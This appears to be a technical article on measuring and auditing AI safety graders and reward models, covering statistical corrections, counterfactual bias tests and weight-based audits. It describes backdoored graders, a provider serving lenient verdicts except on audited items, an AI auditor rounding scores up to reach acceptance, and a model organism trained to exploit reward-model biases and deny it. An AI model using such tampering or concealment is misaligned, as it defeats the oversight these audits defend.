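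### From the observed rate to the true rate

Suppose a safety test measures how often a model's responses break a rule. The grader can miss a violation, or it can flag a harmless response. Its sensitivity, s, is the share of violations that it flags, and its specificity, t, is the share of harmless responses that it passes. If the true violation rate is p, then

observed rate = p × s + (1 − p) × (1 − t)

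The first part is the violations the grader catches, and the second is its false alarms. With p = 4%, s = 90% and t = 98%, the grader correctly flags 3.6% of all responses and wrongly flags another 1.92%, so the observed rate is 5.52%.

To work backwards, call the observed rate q and collect the terms that contain p:

q = p × (s + t − 1) + (1 − t)

p = (q + t − 1) / (s + t − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for AI judges. In the example, it gives 0.0352 / 0.88, which is the true 4%.

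Real safety graders can be much worse than the one in the example. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026) compares a grader with human labels on 5,000 decisions, each about one response and one category of harm. People judged 146 of these (2.9%) to be harmful. The grader caught 70, missed 76 and wrongly flagged 233 others, giving it a sensitivity of 48% and a specificity of 95%. It flagged 6.1% of decisions as harmful, about twice the rate people found. The grader agreed with people about whether the response was harmful in 94% of decisions, but a grader that never flagged anything would have agreed in 97%. In 63 of the 76 misses, the response had an educational or explanatory framing.

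### A grader that spares one vendor

The correction assumes that s and t are the same for the tested responses as for the labelled ones. Suppose a developer measures the grader's sensitivity at 90% on responses from several vendors' models, but the grader catches only 30% of the violations in another vendor's responses. The cause could be a planted bias or an ordinary preference for that vendor's model family. The table compares a typical vendor with the favored one.

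| | Typical vendor | Favored vendor |
|---|---|---|
| True violation rate | 4% | 4% |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 30% |
| Specificity | 98% | 98% |
| Observed rate | 5.52% | 3.12% |
| Corrected with s = 90% | 4.00% | 1.27% |
| Corrected with the vendor's own s | 4.00% | 4.00% |

The favored vendor's model is no safer than the others, but the pooled correction makes it look about three times as safe. The correction also moves its result from 3.12% to 1.27%, further from the true value of 4%.

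A developer therefore needs trusted labels for each evaluated model. These labels would make a bias this large easy to find. Among 500 random responses from the favored vendor, about 20 would be violations, and the grader would flag about 6 of them instead of 18. The developer also needs trusted labels for each subgroup, such as a language or subject. If the grader failed only on one subject that accounted for a twentieth of the violations, the same 500 labels would include about one violation in that subject.

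Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found an example of the problem without any tampering. Two judges marked biology answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. According to the answer key, Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the judges' raw verdicts put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. When Fiedler corrected the scores using the same estimates of sensitivity and specificity for both models, Gemma's apparent deficit grew to 33.0 and 21.8 points, with confidence intervals that excluded zero.

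The judges were much worse at marking Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Fiedler measures a judge's quality by s + t − 1, known as Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. One judge had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's. The correction divides by J, so a small J magnifies any mistake in the estimates. Using a separate correction for each model removed the confident wrong answer, but the intervals were too wide to be useful, running from −63.5 to +52.8 points for one judge.

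Fiedler recommends reporting J for each evaluated model and the difference in J between models. This would have given a clear warning in biology. But in mathematics the difference was small enough to be due to chance, and the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 and 5.7 points behind even though the two models were almost equal.

Judges also differ in the direction of their errors. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a test of whether models respect human rights, one judge, Fanar, missed violations about fourteen times as often as it raised false alarms, while another raised false alarms more often than it missed violations. A third judge's safety filter often blocked it from grading the responses that broke the rules, so leaving out the ungraded responses would have made the evaluated models look safer.

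Sometimes the check finds little difference between vendors. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) evaluates four models that recommend products or films, using a judge from the same company as one of them. The judge understated the error rate by 4.1 percentage points for that model and by 3.9 for the other three, so favoritism was not a concern there.

### Longer rule sets

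A grader's sensitivity can also depend on how many rules it checks at once. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026), asked judges whether a response broke a particular rule, then asked about the same response with a longer set of rules that included it. The judges often found a violation when given the single rule but none when given the longer set.

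In one example, a parent asked whether melatonin was safe for a 10-year-old. The response said it generally was and suggested trying it for a few weeks, without encouraging the parent to ask a doctor. Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged this as breaking a rule against giving regulated advice when given only that rule. It reported no major violations when given 57 rules, including that one, from OpenAI's Model Spec, a document on how OpenAI's models should behave. In another example, a user asked whether their family would be better off if the user died, and the response was yes. Olmo-3-32B, an open model, flagged this as breaking the rule against encouraging self-harm when checking that rule alone, but not when checking all 57.

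Liao and colleagues found that the judges were almost always more lenient with the longer set, and that every model they tested became less consistent as the set grew. Training the judge further and making the rules clearer helped, but telling the judge to reason in a structured way didn't reliably help.

The inconsistency alone doesn't show which verdict is right, because a judge that checks one rule at a time may be too strict. But it means a developer who measures sensitivity one rule at a time shouldn't use that figure to correct the results of a test with 57 rules.

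### Corrections that rest on few labels

If the grader flags a smaller share of responses than its estimated false-alarm rate, the Rogan–Gladen correction gives a negative violation rate. For example, with s = 90% and t = 98%, an observed rate of 1.5% becomes −0.6%. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, three of the four corrected rates for a set of films fell below zero because the specificity estimate was based on only three labels. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses the correction to estimate how often reviewers of scientific papers make similar points, replaces negative results with zero. This avoids an impossible rate but doesn't make the estimate more precise.

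False alarms matter most when violations are rare, because they can then outnumber the real violations. OpenAI's estimate of 466 harassment violations per million for GPT-5.4 Thinking could consist entirely of false alarms if the autograder wrongly flagged about one in 2,100 harmless responses. Measuring a false-alarm rate that low would take many thousands of labels.

Lee and colleagues provide a confidence interval that accounts for the uncertainty in s and t. In the 4% example, 500 randomly chosen labels and unlimited AI verdicts would give an interval of about ±1.5 percentage points. The labels alone would give ±1.7, so the grader adds little precision. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, none of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested would have given a more precise result than human labels alone. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, a judge based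 on GPT-4.1-mini did better.

### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a way to combine many AI verdicts with a few trusted labels that doesn't need separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity. It measures the grader's average error on the labelled responses and subtracts that error from the result for all the others:

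estimate = average grade on the unlabelled responses − average of (grade − trusted label) on the labelled responses

Suppose the grader flags 5.52% of 50,000 responses as violations, and people label another 1,000 chosen at random. Among those 1,000, the grader flags 56 and people find 41 violations, including 36 that the grader flagged. The grader has overcounted by 15 in 1,000, or 1.5 percentage points, so the corrected estimate of the violation rate is 5.52% − 1.5%, or about 4.0%. The 95% confidence interval is ±1.0 point, compared with ±1.2 points for the human labels alone.

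The method makes no assumption about why the grader errs, so it still works for estimating an average when somebody has tampered with the grader. In the earlier example, people checking 1,000 of the favored vendor's responses would find about 40 violations, while the grader flagged 31, and the estimated violation rate would rise from 3.12% to about 4%.

This depends on choosing the labelled responses at random from all those the test covers. If people reviewed only the responses that the grader flagged, they would remove the false alarms but never see the violations it missed, and they would put the favored vendor's violation rate at 1.2%. It is also safer to choose the sample after the grader has given its verdicts. Otherwise, a dishonest provider that knew which responses people would check could grade those honestly.

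A developer may want to add extra violations to the labelled set, because a random sample contains few. Lee and colleagues show that this biases prediction-powered inference. If half of the labelled responses were violations, the grader in the 4% example would undercount violations in that set by 4 percentage points on average, and prediction-powered inference would wrongly raise the estimate to 9.52%. The Rogan–Gladen correction would still give 4%, provided the grader caught the added violations at the same rate as those in the test.

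One refinement relies less on the AI verdicts and more on the human labels when the verdicts are poor. In Fiedler's biology comparison, this version correctly put Gemma ahead but estimated its lead at about 14 points instead of 4.8. A second refinement, from *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (2024), divides the responses into groups and corrects each group separately, which can narrow the interval when the grader is better on some groups than others.

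### How many labels a grader can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, proved that a judge no more accurate than the model it evaluates can't save more than half of the trusted labels. The theorem covers yes-or-no scores and any unbiased method of combining the judge's verdicts with trusted labels from a random sample. Write b for the evaluated model's true score, which in a safety test is the share of its responses that are safe, and a for how often the judge agrees with the trusted labels. If

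0.5 ≤ a ≤ b

then even an unlimited number of AI verdicts is worth no more than doubling the number of trusted labels. More generally, the verdicts multiply the value of the labels by at most 1 / (1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the trusted labels.

For a safety test, there is a fairly simple way to see where the factor of two comes from. The condition a ≤ b means that the judge makes at least as many errors as there are violations. Its errors are the violations it misses plus its false alarms, while the violations are the ones it misses plus the ones it correctly flags. So there must be at least as many false alarms as correct flags. For yes-or-no verdicts,

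ρ² = (s + t − 1) × (share of flags that are correct + share of passes that are correct − 1)

If the judge is better than chance, the first factor is at most 1. The second can't exceed the share of flags that are correct, which is at most a half. So ρ² is at most 0.5, and 1 / (1 − ρ²) is at most 2.

The table applies the formula to the two graders in the example and to the real safety grader described above.

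| Grader | Flags that are correct | ρ² | Most that it can multiply the value of the labels by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example, s = 90% | 65% | 0.57 | 2.3 |
| Example, s = 30% | 38% | 0.10 | 1.1 |
| *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* | 23% | 0.09 | 1.1 |

The first grader can exceed the theorem's factor-of-two limit because its rate of agreement with the trusted labels (97.7%) is higher than the share of responses that are safe (96%), so the theorem's condition doesn't hold. The other two graders would save at most about a tenth of the labels.

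In experiments with exam questions and chatbot answers, Dorner and colleagues found that the factor stayed below two, even in some cases where the judge was the better model, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Judges that gave probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts did slightly better. Larger savings are also possible when judging a response is much easier than writing one, as may be the case when checking responses against some safety rules.

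High agreement doesn't guarantee a correct ranking. A grader that agrees with the trusted labels 95% of the time could overstate one model's score by 5 points and understate another's by 5, so without further checks its rankings are reliable only for models more than 10 points apart. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with human preferences in only 68% of about 55,000 comparisons between chatbots.

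### Twenty-one graders at MagicSchool

MagicSchool makes AI tools for schools and uses AI graders to look for problems such as unsafe advice to students, false claims and excessive praise. In *When Evaluators Cry Wolf*, Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues (2026) studied 21 of these graders, each checking for one type of failure. The graders raised 4,002 flags on 2,482 synthetic cases. After review, only 24 of the flags turned out to be real failures, so 99.4% were false.

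Only about 7.6% of the graders' roughly 52,000 verdicts were false alarms, but real failures were so rare that the false alarms far outnumbered them. The graders also varied a lot, and the one that looked for shallow answers flagged 55% of the cases.

MagicSchool reduced the false alarms by choosing a suitable model for each grader, rewriting the rubrics to require clear failures, and in most cases running the same model several times and raising a flag only if every run did. Flags fell to 88, of which 43 (48.9%) were real. The reviewers checked the first set of flags partly with fixed rules and the second entirely by hand, so the two percentages aren't perfectly comparable. The team also chose the new settings using results on these same cases, so it may see more false alarms on new ones.

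The study provides less evidence about what the graders miss. Rohlfs and colleagues tested them on 570 deliberately obvious failures, and the new versions caught them all. For one of the graders with only 12 test cases, a perfect result is still compatible with a true sensitivity as low as 73.5%. Nobody measured sensitivity to moderate failures, and it may well have fallen. If a single run caught 90% of them and the errors were independent, all five runs would catch a given failure only 59% of the time. The runs use the same model, so their errors are probably correlated and the loss smaller. An attacker who wanted a grader to overlook moderate violations could propose the same kinds of changes, and a test on obvious failures wouldn't expose the problem.

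The study also shows how quickly a calibration can become outdated. When a vendor upgraded the model behind the grader for factual accuracy, the pass rate fell from 97% to 11% in a single day. The team had to investigate to determine that the grader had changed, not the product. Running each new version of the grader on a saved set of labelled responses would make such a change easier to spot.

### Errors in the trusted labels

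All of these methods treat the trusted labels as correct, but people make mistakes and disagree. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), one annotator judged whether responses showed that an attack had got past a model's defences. When the annotator relabelled 124 responses later, 115 labels (93%) were the same. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.69 between two safety experts, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

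A small rate of human error can make a good grader look bad when violations are rare. Suppose 40 of 1,000 responses are violations, and reviewers find them all but mislabel 1% of the harmless responses, adding about 10 false violations. A grader that catches 36 of the 40 real violations and correctly passes the 10 mislabeled responses will appear to catch 36 of 50. Its measured sensitivity falls from 90% to 72%, and the estimated violation rate rises from 4% to 5%.

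Mistakes in reporting can have a similar effect. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* reports a false-negative rate of 9.6% and a false-positive rate of 3.7% for its automated judge, and interprets the first to mean that the judge misses one violation in ten. But the paper's counts are consistent with these figures only if both are shares of all 270 labelled responses. Dividing the missed violations by all violations, and the false positives by all safe responses, gives about 13% in each case. The Rogan–Gladen correction needs these rates.

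Reviewers may also copy the grader's errors. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* showed people the judge's verdict on the labelling form, and acknowledges that this pulls their labels toward the verdict. The annotator in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* did not see the grader's verdicts. In a sample of mostly difficult cases, the annotator found 494 successful attacks and the grader found 402. It also helps if the reviewers did not supply the grader's training preferences. If the same people do both and prefer longer answers, for instance, the trusted labels will share the grader's bias.

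### Rare failures and backdoors

Trusted labels work best against tampering that affects many verdicts. If an attacker's model puts the trigger for a backdoor in every answer, as in the experiments by Tong and colleagues, a small random sample of that model's answers will show that the grader's scores are far too high. Rare failures are much harder to find. If the grader fails on a share f of the responses, the chance that a random sample of n contains no failures is (1 − f)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the auditor needs

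(1 − f)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n of about 3 / f

Checking for a failure that occurs once in 1,000 responses takes about 3,000 labels. *Eat Your Precision* used 40 responses to choose a grader. Even a perfect result on those 40 could rule out only failures that affect more than about 7% of responses.

An auditor may need many more labels to detect a backdoor that makes the grader pass violations. If the trigger appears in one response in 1,000 and only 4% of those responses are violations, the backdoor causes only one wrong verdict per 25,000 responses. The auditor would need about 75,000 labels to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

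Even then, the auditor might not recognize it. A grader with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98% would make about 70 ordinary errors in 3,000 verdicts at a 4% violation rate, and one error caused by a trigger would look much like the rest. To find it, the auditor would have to work out why the grader made each error.

No number of labels is enough if the trigger is absent from the responses the auditor samples from. This could easily happen if the auditor tests the grader on a public benchmark and the trigger appears only in the attacker's own answers. It could also happen in training if the student starts to produce the trigger only after the audit. The auditor has at least some chance of finding the trigger by sampling from the responses the grader is actually scoring, and by continuing to do so throughout training.

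## Testing a grader through its answers alone

An auditor who has no trusted labels and no access to a grader's weights can still test the grader by varying its inputs and comparing the scores. The main tool for such a black-box audit is the counterfactual test, in which the grader scores the same answer twice, with one difference that shouldn't affect the score. The auditor doesn't need to know what score the answer deserves, because an unbiased grader would give the same score both times.

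### A small paired test

Suppose an auditor suspects that a grader favors a company called Northgate. The auditor collects answers like those the grader will score in practice and makes two copies of each, one naming a Northgate model as the author and the other a rival's model. The auditor submits the copies separately, so the grader can't compare them, and subtracts one score from the other.

| Answer | Score as Northgate's | Score as the rival's | Difference |
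|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| 6 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| 7 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 8 | 8 | 7 | 1 |

The average difference is 0.75 points. The differences have a standard deviation of 0.71, so the standard error of the average is 0.71 / √8 = 0.25. With only eight pairs, the 95% confidence interval extends 2.36 standard errors in each direction, from 0.16 to 1.34. The grader probably favors Northgate, but the bias could be trivial or more than one point.

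Using the same answers in both columns makes the test much more precise. If the two columns had come from 16 different answers, the interval would be about ±2.1 points instead of ±0.59, because differences in quality would obscure the effect of the name. With 200 pairs and the same spread, the paired interval would shrink to about ±0.1. The extra grading is worthwhile in training, where a bonus of 0.1 can be enough to change a student's behavior.

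The auditor should also submit some unchanged copies, to see how much the scores vary when nothing is different.

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, define a reward model's bias toward a feature A in the same way:

R(A) = average of (reward with A − reward without A)

The average covers many prompts and pairs of answers. For a judge that only picks a winner, the measure is the share of pairs in which it picks the answer with the feature, so 0.5 means no preference.

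### Features that are easy and hard to change

An auditor can easily swap names, as Betley and colleagues did when they shuffled author labels. To test for favoritism toward a beneficiary, the auditor can swap the company that an answer recommends. The auditor can also change something outside the answer, as Liao and colleagues did when they varied the number of rules a judge had to check.

An auditor can also easily test for order bias by showing a pairwise judge the same two answers in both orders. An unbiased judge would pick the first answer half the time. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) ran this test on 21 judges in *Reliability without Validity*. Gemini 2.5 Pro was 0.2 percentage points from an even split, while Qwen 3 8B was 19.2 points away.

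Length and tone are harder to isolate, because padding an answer can add mistakes and a friendlier version may also be clearer. Norman and colleagues tested for length bias without editing answers. They calculated the correlation between the difference in length and the judge's verdict, and it was below 0.011 for every judge. That is reassuring, but if the longer answers in the set were slightly worse, their lower quality could have hidden a bias toward length. Norman and colleagues also caution that they used only one rubric.

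Auditors usually use a language model to do the rewriting, and the model adds its own style to the text. Wang and colleagues used three rewriting models from different companies and told them to make minimal edits. A bias that appears with all three is less likely to come from one rewriter's style.

### False alarms

The Northgate result has a p-value of 0.02, meaning that a grader with no bias would produce a difference this extreme, relative to its standard error, about 2% of the time. That is fairly good evidence if Northgate was the only company the auditor tested. If the auditor tested 20 companies and reported the most striking result, it is weak. For 20 independent tests of an unbiased grader, the chance of at least one p-value of 0.02 or lower is

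1 − 0.98²⁰ = 33%

At the usual threshold of 0.05, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 20 tests, a threshold of 0.05 becomes 0.0025. This makes each confidence interval only about 1.5 times as wide, and the auditor can restore the original width with about 2.4 times as many pairs.

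A less strict method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported biases. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies

p ≤ 0.05 × rank / number of tests

then reports that result and every one above it. Suppose the five smallest of 20 p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.006, 0.03 and 0.04. Without a correction, the auditor would report all five. Bonferroni keeps only the first, and Benjamini–Hochberg keeps three, because 0.006 is below 0.05 × 3 / 20 = 0.0075. Whichever method the auditor uses, repeating the surviving tests on new answers gives further protection.

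### Searching for unexpected biases

All of this assumes the auditor has thought of the right feature. *BiasScope* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) points out that most research on judges has made the same assumption. Several recent methods instead use a language model to propose features.

Wang and colleagues gave a language model sets of answers with their rewards and asked which features were more common in the high-scoring ones. They tested the suggested features with counterfactual pairs, kept the most promising and had another language model suggest variations on them. A feature counted as a bias if the reward model scored answers higher for having it but a separate judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, rated them worse. They then tested the features on new data with a Bonferroni correction, and tested those that passed again on a third set.

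The target was Skywork-V2-8B, which led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time. The search covered 20 topics and produced 17 candidates, of which 10 passed the final test. The strangest candidate was a preference for triple spaces between words in answers about political events and figures. The search found it by accident, after a typo in one of the sampled answers led the language model to suggest spelling errors. Those lowered the reward model's score. The language model then suggested repeated words, which lowered the score further, and then extra spacing, which raised it.

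A more worrying bias was toward made-up events. Adding specific false details to an answer raised its reward by an average of 2.52, although Claude Sonnet 4.5 preferred the version with them in only 15.6% of pairs.

The search uses Claude Sonnet 4.5 to judge which preferences are undesirable, so it would miss any bias that Claude shares. This matters more for political values or favoritism toward Anthropic than for triple spaces.

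### RewardExplainer

In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to explain why a reward model preferred one answer to another. They tested each explanation with two edits. For example, if the explanation was that the reward model favors confident wording, one edit made the lower-scoring answer more confident, which should raise its reward. The other made the higher-scoring answer less confident, which should lower its reward. They then trained the explainer to prefer explanations that passed both tests.

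Across three reward models, 38% to 48% of the trained explainers' suggestions passed both edit tests, compared with 35% to 38% for GPT-4o. Edits that moved the reward up or down at random would pass about 25% of the time. The explanations were much better at predicting which answer the reward model preferred, with 82% to 92% accuracy. An explanation can therefore predict a preference without identifying its cause, so an auditor shouldn't trust one that hasn't passed both edit tests.

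The researchers identified six possible biases from 50 pairs of answers scored by RM-Mistral-7B, one of the reward models. The model appeared to give higher scores for padding, polished language, repeating the user's own details, adding related topics, assertive wording and precise statements of uncertainty. A change can be as small as one word, as in the paper's example of assertive wording, where "You can expect around 70% accuracy" becomes "You should expect around 70% accuracy".

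A preference for stated uncertainty seems to contradict Fein and colleagues, who found that reward models penalize hedging. Both findings could be right, since "80–90% confidence" may sound expert while "I'm not entirely sure" sounds weak. The list also partly reflects prior guesses, because the explainer's training data included examples of known reward-hacking patterns.

He and colleagues then tried to remove the biases. They took pairs of answers with a known human preference, added one of the biased features to the worse answer, and trained the reward model to keep preferring the better one. For comparison, they trained another copy on the same amount of ordinary preference data. The table shows accuracy on RewardHackBench, which tests resistance to such tricks, and on JudgeBench, which tests general grading.

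| Reward model | Test | Before | Ordinary data | Targeted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | RewardHackBench | 70.2% | 74.8% | 77.8% |
| FsfairX | JudgeBench | 58.6% | 59.4% | 60.3% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | RewardHackBench | 70.2% | 76.2% | 78.7% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | JudgeBench | 63.5% | 61.6% | 62.2% |
| Skywork (1.7B) | RewardHackBench | 76.9% | 77.6% | 78.0% |
| Skywork (1.7B) | JudgeBench | 70.7% | 71.5% | 70.3% |

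The targeted training did little or no harm to general grading. JudgeBench accuracy rose by 1.7 points for one model and fell by 1.3 and 0.4 for the others. The test used only a few hundred questions, so changes this small could be due to chance. Training on ordinary data alone produced 60% to 70% of each improvement on RewardHackBench. Targeting the specific biases added 3.1 points for FsfairX, 2.5 for RM-Mistral-7B and 0.4 for Skywork.

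### UNMASK

An auditor can also look for shortcuts in preference data before anyone trains a grader on it. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) had a language model suggest surface patterns, such as an answer having more than a certain number of list items, and write each one as a short piece of code that returns true or false. They ran the code on every example, used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to select patterns that predicted the label, and checked them again on data they had set aside.

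They applied this to RewardBench 2, the benchmark that Skywork-V2-8B led. In the part that tests whether an answer stays on topic, nine of the ten strongest patterns concerned structure, mostly length and formatting, rather than particular words. Markdown headings predicted the preferred answer in the factuality questions, and a teacherly opening predicted it in mathematics. For instructions with precise requirements, none of 95 candidate patterns survived. A reward model could therefore beat chance on several parts of the benchmark without judging content, so a developer who picks a grader by its benchmark score may pick one that uses these shortcuts.

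Some of these patterns may not be shortcuts. Apologetic refusals perfectly predicted the label in the safety questions, but refusing is often the right response to a dangerous request.

A pattern in the data also doesn't prove that a model trained on it uses the pattern. Ravuru and Srivastava tested this only on text classifiers, by removing a pattern from an example and checking whether the prediction changed. They found ten patterns in a task about whether one sentence follows from another. BERT relied on nine of them and RoBERTa on six. One pattern raised the odds of a label about tenfold, but neither classifier used it.

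They didn't try to remove biases from graders either, so their results on general accuracy come from classifiers. For a BERT classifier that detects toxic comments, their best method raised accuracy on the group with the lowest accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%, but lowered average accuracy from 92.6% to 91.0%. Another method did better on harmless comments about all eight demographic groups when it used UNMASK's patterns instead of a simple list of words, but it did worse on toxic comments about all eight, which would matter in a safety grader.

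### Google's three-part audit

In October 2026 Google published guidance on auditing judges, as reported by Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*. It has three parts:

- Score the same output several times. Large swings suggest that the rubric is ambiguous.
- Compare the judge with human experts, using a measure that corrects for chance agreement.
- Use several judges. Google suggests giving each criterion to a separate judge, and running at least two different models on the same output to spot disagreements.

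Repeated scoring would catch random errors but not a consistent bias. Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B had a test–retest reliability of 0.992, where 1 is perfect, but also the largest position bias of the 21 judges. It repeats its verdicts very reliably, including those that depend on the order of the answers. A grader with a planted bias could pass a repeated-scoring check for the same reason. Norman and colleagues therefore recommend also swapping the order of the answers, and treating high reliability with suspicion until the judge has passed that test.

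The evidence is mixed on whether splitting a verdict into separate criteria helps. Yang and colleagues found that it reduced self-preference, but in RAND's comparison of automated grading methods, it consistently did worse than simpler approaches. A single rubric reduced the error most, by 9 to 25 percentage points.

Scoring each criterion separately allows a check that doesn't require guessing the bias first. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) measure how much of a judge's overall verdict can be explained by its scores on the rubric's criteria. If a grader gives pairs of answers identical marks on every criterion but always ranks the one from Northgate higher, something outside the rubric is affecting the verdict. A grader that also raised Northgate's marks on the individual criteria would pass this check.

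### Auditing agents

An auditing agent is an AI system that plans and runs its own tests. The published results are mostly about chatbots. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent that held hundreds of conversations with each model found 7 of 10 planted behaviors. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) extended this kind of test to 56 models with hidden behaviors, including loyalties, that the models don't disclose when asked. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) describes agents that look for faults in benchmarks, such as contradictory answer keys. None of these projects used an agent to test graders, although graders should be easy to test this way, because an agent can run thousands of paired tests and compare the scores.

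Success rates also depend on what the agent knows at the start. *How to train your model organism* (2026) studies medical models with deliberately planted demographic biases, and its auditing agent starts with ten examples. Three show the bias, two show similar cases with the patient's demographic group changed, and five are ordinary questions. The agent then investigates and concludes that the model is biased, that it is clean, or that the evidence is inconclusive. An auditor of a tampered grader would rarely start with three examples of the bias.

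### Test items with known answers

A one-time audit can't detect changes that a provider makes to the grader afterward. A developer could keep checking by mixing test items with known answers into the responses the grader scores every day. If 50 of these items are violations, a grader with 90% sensitivity should flag about 45. If it flags 30, something has changed. Without these test items, people would have to review about 1,250 ordinary responses to find 50 violations at a violation rate of 4%.

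The test items should include many answers that should fail. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias* reports that 14 language models recognized valid feedback more than 96% of the time but were worse at catching invalid feedback. Google's Chrome for Developers guide *Set up a basic judge model (part 2)* suggests 10 passing examples and 20 failing ones, including both subtle and obvious failures.

Apollo Research (2026) inserted realistic failures into real AI coding sessions and tested judges on 2,904 sessions. Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to grade severely and Claude's Sonnet and Opus models more leniently, so at the same alarm threshold, one judge could flag a session that another would not.

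The developer should check the score as well as the written comments. In *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026), researchers planted a flaw in 23 research packages and had an AI auditor review them. The auditor flagged the flaw as critical in 22, but didn't lower the relevant score as far as the rubric required. In 17 of the 23, it also rounded the overall average up just enough for acceptance. The paper suggests letting the model list problems and having ordinary code calculate the verdict.

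Both of these studies used separate test sets, not live grading. Netflix checks a judge in live use, but with human reviewers instead of planted items. According to FORSMILE's *NetflixのAI審査員（LLM-as-a-Judge）* (2026), the judge screens AI-written explanations of why a viewer might like a film or series, and handled several hundred thousand a week during a trial. People regrade about 300 a week, and the team readjusts the judge if it has drifted. If those 300 are a random sample, they will probably include an example of any kind of failure that affects at least 1% of verdicts.

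If planted items look like ordinary traffic, a dishonest provider can't send them to an honest grader and everything else to a lenient one. The developer can also plant counterfactual pairs, submitting the same answer on different days under different company names. The developer would need to keep writing new items in case the provider learned to recognize the old ones.

### Conditions that nobody tests

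A counterfactual test measures the average bias over its items. If a grader gives Northgate 3 extra points, but only on a subject that makes up 1% of the items, the average bias is 0.03 points. A test with 200 pairs and an interval of ±0.1 would miss it. If the test doesn't include that subject, the average bias is zero.

A grader can have a bias that appears only on certain prompts even if nobody has tampered with it. Wang and colleagues found that Skywork-V2-8B had no general preference for lists but a strong one when users asked for instructions on an everyday task. An auditor who used only a broad mix of prompts would have concluded that it didn't favor lists.

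If the auditor knows the list of subjects, they can test each one separately. With 100 subjects and 200 pairs for each, the grader has to score 40,000 answers, which is feasible. But a trigger can be any phrase. Christian and colleagues could score all of the roughly 85,000 tokens in a vocabulary as one-word answers. There are about 7 billion sequences of two tokens, and a trigger can be longer.

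Automated searches don't solve this problem, because they build their suggestions from the answers they see. Wang and colleagues planted three known biases in a reward model to test when their search would suggest the right feature. It did best when many of the sampled answers had the feature and many didn't, and it did poorly when the feature was rare. Formal guarantees have the same weakness. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) describes a method that provably limits the effect of a judge's biases, but only the biases that somebody can measure.

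Audits are easier when the auditor knows who might benefit from tampering. Lamerton and Roger's black-box audits of secretly loyal models mostly failed unless the auditors knew the beneficiary, and often failed even then. A grader's plausible beneficiaries may be fairly few, starting with the companies whose models it scores, the company that supplies it and their main investors. An auditor can test each of these names across every subject the grader will handle. If no bias appears, the auditor can say that the names have little effect on grades in those subjects, but a grader that favors one of them only when an untested phrase is present would produce the same result.

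## Examining a grader's weights and training history

Black-box tests can miss a bias that appears only under conditions nobody thought to try. An auditor with more access can look for other traces of the bias. Some methods need only the grader's next-token probabilities and a copy of the base model it came from. Others need the grader's activations (the numbers inside the model as it processes text) or permission to train it further. Access to the developer's training records is separate from access to the weights, and an auditor may get one without the other.

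### Comparing a model with its base

Most graders are fine-tuned general-purpose models. An auditor who has both the original model and the fine-tuned one can search for whatever the fine-tuning changed without first guessing what it was.

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, do this with logits, the scores that a language model gives to every token before it converts them into probabilities. For a token v that could follow a text x, they calculate

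Δ(v, x) = logit of v in the fine-tuned model − logit of v in the base model

The researchers run both models on about 1,000 ordinary web texts. At each of the first 30 positions in a text, they list the 100 tokens whose scores increase most, then rank all tokens by how often they appear on these lists. The texts needn't relate to the fine-tuning, because a model trained on baking documents, for example, may give "cake" a slightly higher score everywhere.

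Their most relevant test used a model organism, a model that researchers give a known hidden behavior so they can test audits on it. Marks and colleagues built the original in 2025, and this was an open copy based on Llama 3.3 70B. Its makers trained it to believe 52 made-up claims about reward models, such as that they prefer recipes with chocolate. They also trained it to exploit those supposed preferences in its answers and to deny doing so.

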